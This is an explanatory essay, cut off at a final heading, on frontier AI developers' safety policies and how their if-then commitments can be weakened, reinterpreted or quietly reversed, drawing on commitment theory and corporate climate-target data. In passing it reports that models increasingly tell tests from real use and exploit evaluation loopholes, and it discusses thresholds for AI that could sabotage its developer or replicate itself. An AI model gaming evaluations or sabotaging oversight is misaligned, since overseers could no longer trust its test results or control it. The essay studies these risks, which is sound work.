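# How AI developers' safety commitments are made hard to reverse quietly

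## What AI developers promise in their safety policies

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies have published one. The central promise is usually that if a model becomes able to help with a specified kind of serious harm, the developer will not go further until it has strengthened its protections. Developers first adopted these policies voluntarily, and in most cases a developer can rewrite its own policy.

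Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In an international scientific assessment of AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Because of this breadth, a model that can explain virology to a medical student can also explain it to someone who intends harm, and its developer often learns what the model can do only after training it. In its first safety policy, Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

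### How an if-then commitment works

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires a response. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises named safeguards or a delay if a model reaches a capability threshold.

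The standard example is biological weapons, where the fear is that a model could replace the human expert a would-be attacker lacks. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through such a case. Its threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model has that ability may release it only in forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, which might require refusal training, filters and monitoring. The developer must also keep the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse.

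A developer that cannot manage both should neither release the model nor store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, because by the time the model clearly has the ability, its weights already exist.

It is hard to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. A decisive experiment would ask novices to build and release a weapon, some with the model and some without it, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers use easier tests instead, most often questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but a good score does little to show whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and a long laboratory trial that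 it supported had not settled whether the risk was high.

Developers can allow for the uncertainty by acting before a model has clearly reached the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), each added protections to new models because its own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic's protections included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

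Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment, because it requires little more than testing until a model comes close to being dangerous. Anthropic also hoped that its own policy's rule against launching models without safeguards would push its staff to build the safeguards faster, and that competitors would copy the policy.

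### How the policies spread

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and protect model weights. Anthropic said the last commitment meant treating the weights as core intellectual property. The commitments did not link specific levels of danger to specific responses.

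Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It drew on ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program was at level 1, the company's models of the day were at level 2, and level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of autonomy. Each level had its own requirements for storing a model's weights and for deploying the model. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet those requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement titled after the British government's name for such policies, Anthropic called this promise to pause perhaps the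 most notable aspect of the RSP.

OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework rated models from low to critical in four risk categories. With safeguards in place, OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below and continue developing only those that scored high or below. OpenAI reorganised the scheme around two thresholds in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well.

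Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defined "Critical Capability Levels" but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, let the company decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

The same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments; four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) summarizes the core of the pledge as evaluating models for severe risks and putting the necessary mitigations in place. The signatories also agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Three companies had already tried this format, and the summit made it an industry pledge, but no government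 gained the power to enforce it.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. In an index of the documents, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the group listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The twelve vary a good deal in what they promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a count:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
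|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Provisions for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Every company kept the ability to revise its policy, and a third stated no conditions for halting development, which is the most demanding promise a developer can make. The policies also differ in how firmly they are worded. Meta wrote that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

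Governments then began to require such documents, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Developers sometimes put their legal duties and their voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those rules. Anthropic (2026) still described the RSP as voluntary on 2 December 2026.

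### Who decides whether the promise applies

One company usually fills every role in these arrangements. It defines the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the text.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, ordinarily decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or release. The officer also interprets the policy where judgement is needed, and the two propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that has powers over the board. Anthropic must send its risk assessment to outside reviewers only if the Trust asks, or if the assessment covers models above a very high threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

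It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the people who decide have a stake in the answer. A finding that it has can bring costly safeguards or a pause, so the developer has a reason not to make that finding. Anthropic made this argument itself when it rewrote its policy in 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Williams and Freund think the rewrite leaves the underlying problem in place because the company is still "grading its own homework", in that it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

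Developers' self-assessments sometimes go against their own interests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. But outsiders cannot tell from such cases how often developers have seen equally unclear results and carried on.

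Loose wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise, as when it promises "sufficient" safeguards and decides for itself what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the safety practices of AI companies, thought version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was better than the previous version. But its *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had generally not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

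### Breaking, reinterpreting and amending a promise

A developer can escape a promise by breaking it, by reinterpreting its existing wording in a more convenient way, or by amending the text and complying with the new version.

Anthropic did all of these on a small scale in its first year under the RSP. In an October 2024 review, posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to change the policy first. The new version of the RSP extended the interval to six months and resolved the ambiguity. Anthropic had respectable reasons, since the short interval led to rushed tests and it judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But the company was judging its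 own conduct, and it could do the same things with a more important promise.

An amendment can change a promise by redefining a word in it. In Anthropic's 2023 RSP, "catastrophic" meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.4, it refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". On most readings that is a higher bar, and it changes what every sentence containing the word covers.

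A company quietly reverses a commitment when it weakens or breaks it without announcing or explaining the change. In an open revision, the company weakens the commitment publicly, identifies the change and gives reasons. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 was an open revision, because the company published the new text and argued for it. Reinterpretation is the easiest change to keep quiet, since the published wording stays the same. An amendment leaves evidence as long as somebody has the old version, and METR's *Published company policies* includes every edition of the RSP from 1.0 to 3.4.

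An open revision can still remove a protection, but it gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object. Developers also need some room to revise. Anthropic wrote its first policy for models that did not yet exist, left the requirements for level 4 and above undefined, and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". An unchangeable policy would have locked in guesses made in 2023, including the three-month interval.

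A developer that wants to bind itself needs to be able to revise its commitments as it learns, but not just because they become inconvenient. It has to choose a trigger, meaning which result on which test counts as reaching the threshold. It also has to choose a response, such as a filter, tighter security or holding models back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace. The developer also needs to limit any escape clause, a written exception that lets it relax a commitment, usually because a competitor has not matched it. It needs rules for change, which cover who may amend the text, with how much notice and with what explanation. It needs outside checks, which means deciding who else sees the evidence.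 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes evaluators who work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Finally, the developer has to choose a penalty, meaning what the company or its managers lose if they break the promise. Penalties are not among the nine elements that METR found recurring across the twelve published frameworks.

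## What makes a promise costly to break

Breaking a promise can hurt a company even when the promise specifies no penalty. Staff may resign, customers may stop trusting it, and legislators may replace the promise with a law. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied when such losses are large enough to make someone keep a promise.

Much of this work goes back to a house sale that the economist Schelling (1956) described in *An Essay on Bargaining*. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer achieves nothing by announcing a limit of $16,000, because they would still rather pay $19,000 than go without the house. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave them $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000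 better off. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer has gained by making one of their own options worse.

The buyer's bet with a third party works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling noticed that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. Bets with many people would hold better, because the seller would have to buy out every one of them. By the same reasoning, a penalty that a company's own board can waive does little to bind the company.

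Most safety policies stake the developer's reputation instead of money. Schelling thought this could be a powerful commitment, but only if the audience knows both the original position and the final outcome. A published framework tells the audience the original position, but the outcome is harder for them to know when the company runs the tests itself. Schelling also noted that someone who wants to give way looks for a reinterpretation of the original commitment. If a word such as "productivity" has several meanings, the audience cannot say exactly what would count as compliance. A promise of "sufficient" safeguards can be reinterpreted in the same way.

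### Why the best plan changes later

Schelling's buyer faces an opponent, but a developer with a safety policy also has to worry about its own later decisions. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analysed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using a flood plain as one example. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the levees.

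Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone use it freely, but if inventors expected that, fewer would invent.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if in every period it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. In their two-period version, a social objective S depends on people's actions, x₁ and x₂, and on the government's policies, π₁ and π₂. People choose x₁ partly according to the π₂ they expect. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as settled, and so leaves this term out of its calculation:

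(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

This term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. Unless it is zero, choosing the best action at each step gives a worse overall result than making the best plan at the start and keeping to it. This happens because policymakers cannot change what people have already done. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymakers are neither stupid nor evil, and do not neglect the future.

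Suppose an AI developer promises to hold back any model that crosses a threshold. In response, legislators postpone a bill, safety researchers join the company, and a competitor adopts a similar rule. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already had much of the benefit of its promise, while most of the cost of keeping it is still to come. Managers who made the promise sincerely may then honestly conclude that releasing the model is best. Their sincerity is therefore weak evidence of what they will do later, and outsiders who understand this will trust the promise less from the start.

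### Audiences, and who ties whom

Political scientists have studied what could make a leader keep an inconvenient promise. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", which grow as the public confrontation goes on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so its threats are easier to believe.

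Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show resolve. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't carry out a threat, or sink costs, by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops. A developer ties its hands when it publicly vows to pause. It sinks costs when it builds expensive safeguards before it needs them, which also makes the promise cheaper to keep.

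In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that some real leaders do bluff.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states hardly ever tie their hands, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Every alliance since 1945, on Reiter's account, includes flexible language that lets members stay out of a fight. Allowing for that language, Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty in the whole period. That record is weak evidence of whether states keep difficult promises, since they avoided making them. A developer with a loosely worded safety policy could have an equally clean record. Reiter does, however, expect people to bind themselves more readily in fields where being believed matters more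 and a mistake would do less harm than a war.

It also matters whether people are binding themselves or others. The classic image of self-binding is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, but who also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. The mast has since come up in arguments about how tightly Anthropic's policy bound the company. Elster recounts that many writers have seen constitutions as a similar way for a people to protect itself against its own predictable mistakes. But by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had come to doubt that view, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip had remarked that nobody in politics wants to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster considered this too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making.

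Safety policies fit Seip's remark fairly well, because the executives who sign one may mainly want to restrain their successors, their own product teams or their competitors. Anthropic said it hoped other companies would copy its policy. But successors never agreed to the restraint, and they usually inherit the power to amend it.

### A model of the developer's choice

Suppose an AI model has crossed a threshold and its developer must decide whether to hold it back as promised. If the developer keeps the promise, it loses gains worth B. If it revises the promise openly, it suffers a loss of R, which covers criticism, resignations, lost trust and any other consequences of the announcement. If it reverses the promise quietly, it suffers a loss of C if outsiders find out, which happens with probability p, so the expected loss is p × C. In this simplified account, the developer chooses the option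 with the smallest of B, R and p × C.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, with B = 500 and C = 1,000 throughout.

| Chance of discovery (p) | Keep the promise (B) | Revise openly (R) | Reverse quietly (p × C) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 300 | 200 | Reverse quietly |
| 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 600 | Revise openly |
| 0.6 | 500 | 600 | 600 | Keep the promise |
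| 0.2 | 500 | 600 | 200 | Reverse quietly |

With R at 300, the developer switches from quiet reversal to open revision once p passes 0.3. Better detection beyond that point doesn't lead it to keep the promise, because even if discovery were certain, it would lose 300 by revising openly and 500 by keeping the promise. It keeps the promise only when the losses from quiet reversal and open revision both exceed 500, which here requires p above 0.5 and R above 500.

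An image Schelling borrowed from the journalist Walter Lippmann applies here. Anyone can break a jewellery shop's plate glass window, but the window helps protect the shop because breaking it causes an uproar. The uproar deters thieves if they expect somebody to respond.

All four quantities can change. B rises when a competitor is about to launch something similar, and falls if the safeguards are ready or the competitor has to follow the same rule. If B rose to 900, an R of 600 would no longer be enough. Statutory fines can add to C. Loose wording reduces the expected cost of a quiet reversal because fewer outsiders recognise the reversal and those who do have trouble proving it. The developer acts on its own estimate of p, so an inspection regime that it doesn't take seriously has little effect.

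R is the hardest to estimate because it depends mostly on how other people react. A company that weakens its policy after three competitors have done so will probably face a weaker reaction than the company that went first.

The model assumes that managers consider only the developer's gains and losses. Some would keep a promise at a loss because they gave their word, or because they fear the harm the AI could do. But B includes only the developer's gains, not the harm to everyone else, so breaking the promise can be best for the company even when it is terrible for the public.

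### The case for flexibility

R should not necessarily be as high as possible. People usually have good reason to want more options, as Elster points out, and a developer writing rules for models that do not yet exist has better reason than most. It may discover that a test it named measures very little, or that a safeguard it required does not work. If it cannot change the rule, it bears B without gaining any safety. A developer can therefore fear committing to the wrong pause, much as Reiter's statesmen fear the wrong war.

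Rigid rules can also discourage candour. A developer already has a reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold, and an automatic six-month halt would strengthen that reason. Because the developer controls much of the evidence, a reformer who raises R and C may unintentionally lower p.

These objections are serious for a promise that nobody can ever change, but weaker for one that the developer can change only slowly and in public. Even then, it is hard to tell a good reason for change from a convenient one. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, puts a version of this problem to graduate students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who orders them to tie him up or the one who later begs them to let him go. In Homer the crew can tell because the first Ulysses warned them about the second. A developer gives no such clear signal. When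 it asks to loosen a threshold, it may have learned that the threshold was wrong, or it may be worried about a competitor's launch, and the two requests can look identical from outside.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and arrangements that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years.

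A delay works because it removes much of the immediate reward for changing the rule. In the case where R is 300 and p is 0.6, suppose a notice period would cost the developer 250 of the 500 it hoped to gain. Open revision now costs 300 + 250 = 550, so the developer keeps its promise. But if the threshold is badly wrong and would needlessly hold back one model after another, keeping it would cost the developer far more than 500, and correcting it would still be worth 550. A delay won't prevent every bad revision, since a developer would also accept the wait if it expected enormous profits from a dangerous model.

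The length of the delay matters. With a two-year delay before changes took effect, Anthropic would still have been bound in December 2026 by the text it adopted in October 2024, including its pause commitment and any mistakes. An exception for emergencies would help, but if the developer decides what counts as an emergency, it regains most of the discretion it gave up.

### What companies paid for missing climate targets

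The model assumes that R and C are substantial, meaning that somebody reacts when a company drops a public promise. Corporate climate targets offer a way to check this. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) follows 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It uses the firms' own reports to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. It includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a firm's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy.

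They counted a target as failed if the firm reported in 2021 that it had fallen short. They counted it as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having met it, but still reported to CDP on other matters.

| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

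More than three times as many targets disappeared as openly failed. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2017 Finnair said that by 2020 it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention the target, but the company had two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

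Where Jiang and colleagues could check the emissions figures, 63% of the firms whose targets had disappeared would have missed them. Some firms probably dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. The pandemic does not explain many of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

The firms seldom publicized their failures. All twelve that issued press releases about their results had succeeded. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure.

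The study looked for a penalty by comparing how firms that missed their targets and firms that met them fared before and after the results came out. It found no significant difference in share prices, environmental ratings, the tone of press coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Further tests gave little support to the idea that outsiders excused failure because the targets had been ambitious, because of the pandemic, or because they had already reacted to earlier progress reports. Yet when firms had first announced the targets, their environmental ratings and press coverage improved, although their share prices did not respond.

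The press covered three of the firms that failed, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% relative to what the market would predict, and both firms faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases cannot show that the articles caused the falls, but they suggest, as Jiang and colleagues do, that firms that admit failure may suffer more than firms that hide it. In the model's terms, R was small but p × C was close to zero.

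Disclosure rules did not obviously help. Targets disappeared at 34% of firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure and 22% of firms elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it, or that firms elsewhere may have reported their successes less accurately. Disappearances were rarer in countries with a freer press and among firms whose emissions already attracted more coverage, which suggests that disclosure rules depend on people reading the disclosures.

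These findings are limited because the firms chose to set targets and reported their own progress, and 88 failures may be too few to detect a modest penalty. The study also leaves out employees, customers and regulators, whose reactions may matter more to an AI developer than environmental ratings do.

The comparison with AI is better for some kinds of reversal than for others. About a dozen developers have published frameworks, so journalists and researchers can follow each of them far more closely than anyone followed a thousand emissions targets. An AI company that deleted a well-known commitment from its policy would probably draw more attention than those 320 firms did. Reinterpreting a commitment would be harder for outsiders to detect. An emissions target has a number and a due date, so an outsider with the emissions data can work out whether the firm met it. A capability threshold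 has no due date, and outsiders may never learn that the developer had an ambiguous result to judge.

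## Writing a threshold whose crossing can be checked

Outsiders can catch a developer breaking an if-then commitment only if they can tell that its condition has been met. How easily they can tell depends on the trigger, which may be a written description of a dangerous ability, a score on a named test, an amount of training compute, or an outcome such as a sudden speed-up in AI progress.

| Trigger | Who can check it | How a developer could game it | How it ages |
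|---|---|---|---|
| Described capability | Experts with access to the model, who may disagree | Read the description narrowly | Slowly |
| Score on a named test | Anyone with the model and the test | Test half-heartedly, or train on the questions | Within months or a few years |
| Training compute | The developer, its cloud provider, or an inspector with the records | Stop just below the line, or shift computing into work that doesn't count | Steadily, as training becomes more efficient |
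| Observed outcome | People with the developer's internal data | Pick a convenient baseline, or credit another cause | Slowly, but the evidence arrives late |

Thresholds that describe the dangerous ability itself last longest because they don't depend on a way of measuring it. They also leave the most room for argument, though careful drafting can reduce it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. Under the current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent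 PhD graduates, and that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed year, a developer could compare each new model with the previous one, find a small difference every time, and never reach the threshold.

Test scores are easier to check but go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Anthropic stopped naming specific tests in its policy in 2024 because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

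A low score can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. And in its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the effect was probably small, but an outsider who saw only the scores could not have known about the omission.

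Compute is the easiest trigger to apply in advance, because a developer has to reserve the chips before it starts training. It measures how much computation goes into a model, not how dangerous the model is, so it works best for deciding when to look more closely. Anthropic used it this way in 2024, when it required a full assessment each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, so a new method that gets the same results from half the operations doubles the effective compute of a training run.

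### When the evidence is unclear

A policy also needs a rule for ambiguous test results. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer must act as if the model has crossed the threshold unless it has good evidence that the model hasn't. Under the opposite rule, the developer can carry on as before until it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

Suppose a company's experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company has to act if its policy requires it to rule out a crossing and that means getting the chance below 5%, but it can carry on if it only has to act when a crossing is more likely than not. Anthropic's policy gives no such percentages, so much depends on how its executives interpret the wording.

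The choice of rule also affects how well a company tests. A company that must act only once it finds danger saves money by testing poorly. Requiring it to act unless it can rule out danger reverses that incentive, because poor tests leave doubt and the company must then pay to act.

In October 2024 Anthropic took on the burden of proof by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It has since moved that burden for the automated research threshold. Under version 3.4, a model reaches this threshold if "we determine" that it meets the definition, so an unresolved doubt no longer counts as a crossing. But the threshold for AI that might sabotage its developer's work applies once it is "plausible" that the system could do serious and irreversible damage.

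As models improve, a developer using the "cannot rule out" rule can rule out less and less, and it comes under pressure to accept weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, but wrote that such decisions were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. People can agree much more easily on whether a new model outperforms a known one than on whether it could replace a junior researcher.

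Developers can also leave a safety margin. Under the 2023 RSP, Anthropic tested models at each fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for its tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute of the real threshold. If the warning level is 100 units, for example, the real threshold is 600. A model tested at 99 units would trigger no warning, and its next test would come at 396 units, well past the warning level but still below the threshold by a factor of about 1.5.

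A margin of six times the effective compute works only if somebody can predict what a model will be able to do with that much compute. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates.

A developer needs less foresight to set an early-warning level. It picks a lesser ability that is easier to test for and promises to prepare when a model reaches it. But the warning comes too late if the safeguards take a year to build and models go from the lesser ability to the dangerous one in six months.

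### How Anthropic rewrote its automated-research threshold

AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of all other dangerous abilities, perhaps so much that a company couldn't test for them in time. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for this risk five times in less than three years.

| Version | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation: roughly, a model can copy itself, obtain resources and adapt without human help |
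| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomy becomes a checkpoint; a new threshold covers AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One threshold: compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or doubling the rate of progress expected without AI's help |
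| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

Reaching the 2023 threshold would have raised the required safeguards automatically, while reaching the 2024 checkpoint only led to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since decided that autonomy at that level did not justify the stronger safeguards. Outsiders can't easily judge this explanation without knowing what Anthropic had learned about the threats.

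The lower of the two 2025 levels served as an early warning, since a model would probably be able to do a junior researcher's job before it could double the pace of the whole field. Anthropic removed that level on 24 February 2026, two weeks after writing that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached it. The separate sabotage threshold and the regular Risk Reports still serve some of its purpose. But Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 of the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

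The April revision fixed an ambiguity that readers had spotted. The February wording could have meant doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the rate of improvement, which is much harder to double. On its updates page, Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it described "some substantive changes" to this definition. Both documents are public, and Anthropic published a version with the edits marked, so anyone can compare the wordings and judge how substantive the change was.

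### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

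AI researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build data centres. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve by the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company would need three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could therefore be far from the threshold.

The July revision made the threshold harder to meet when AI is only making up for a slowdown. Suppose chip shortages and harder research problems would have cut growth in effective compute to threefold a year, but AI researchers keep it at the old ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without them, because ninefold growth amounts to two threefold increases in a year. That satisfied the comparison in the April version, but it doesn't satisfy the July version, because ninefold is no faster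 than before. Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend may simply continue, and that the threshold is meant for the start of a dramatic feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. The revision also replaced a requirement that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration with one that this "seems likely".

Anthropic's argument makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration. But a company in that situation would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and its staff might struggle to check the work. The July definition doesn't cover this unless the AI could also replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

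The threshold applies when Anthropic's staff "observe or expect" a doubling. If they had to observe one, they might need a year of data, during which AI would advance as much as it normally does in two. Adding "or expect" lets the company act on a forecast. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on expectations rather than observations. The wording is less effective at constraining a company that is reluctant to act, because its executives can deny expecting a doubling and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise.

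Even a clear doubling doesn't show what caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at an index that combines many tests into one measure of AI ability. OpenAI's rate of improvement on it roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for good results). Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

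This doesn't settle whether Anthropic met its own definition, because the policy requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause of much of the doubling. It is more relevant to whether further acceleration is likely, since gains from AI that improves AI research might keep compounding, unlike a one-off gain from a new training method.

An outsider would need internal data to choose between these explanations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Those figures could show that AI was doing most of the research, but somebody would still have to estimate how fast the company would have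 advanced without it.

### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

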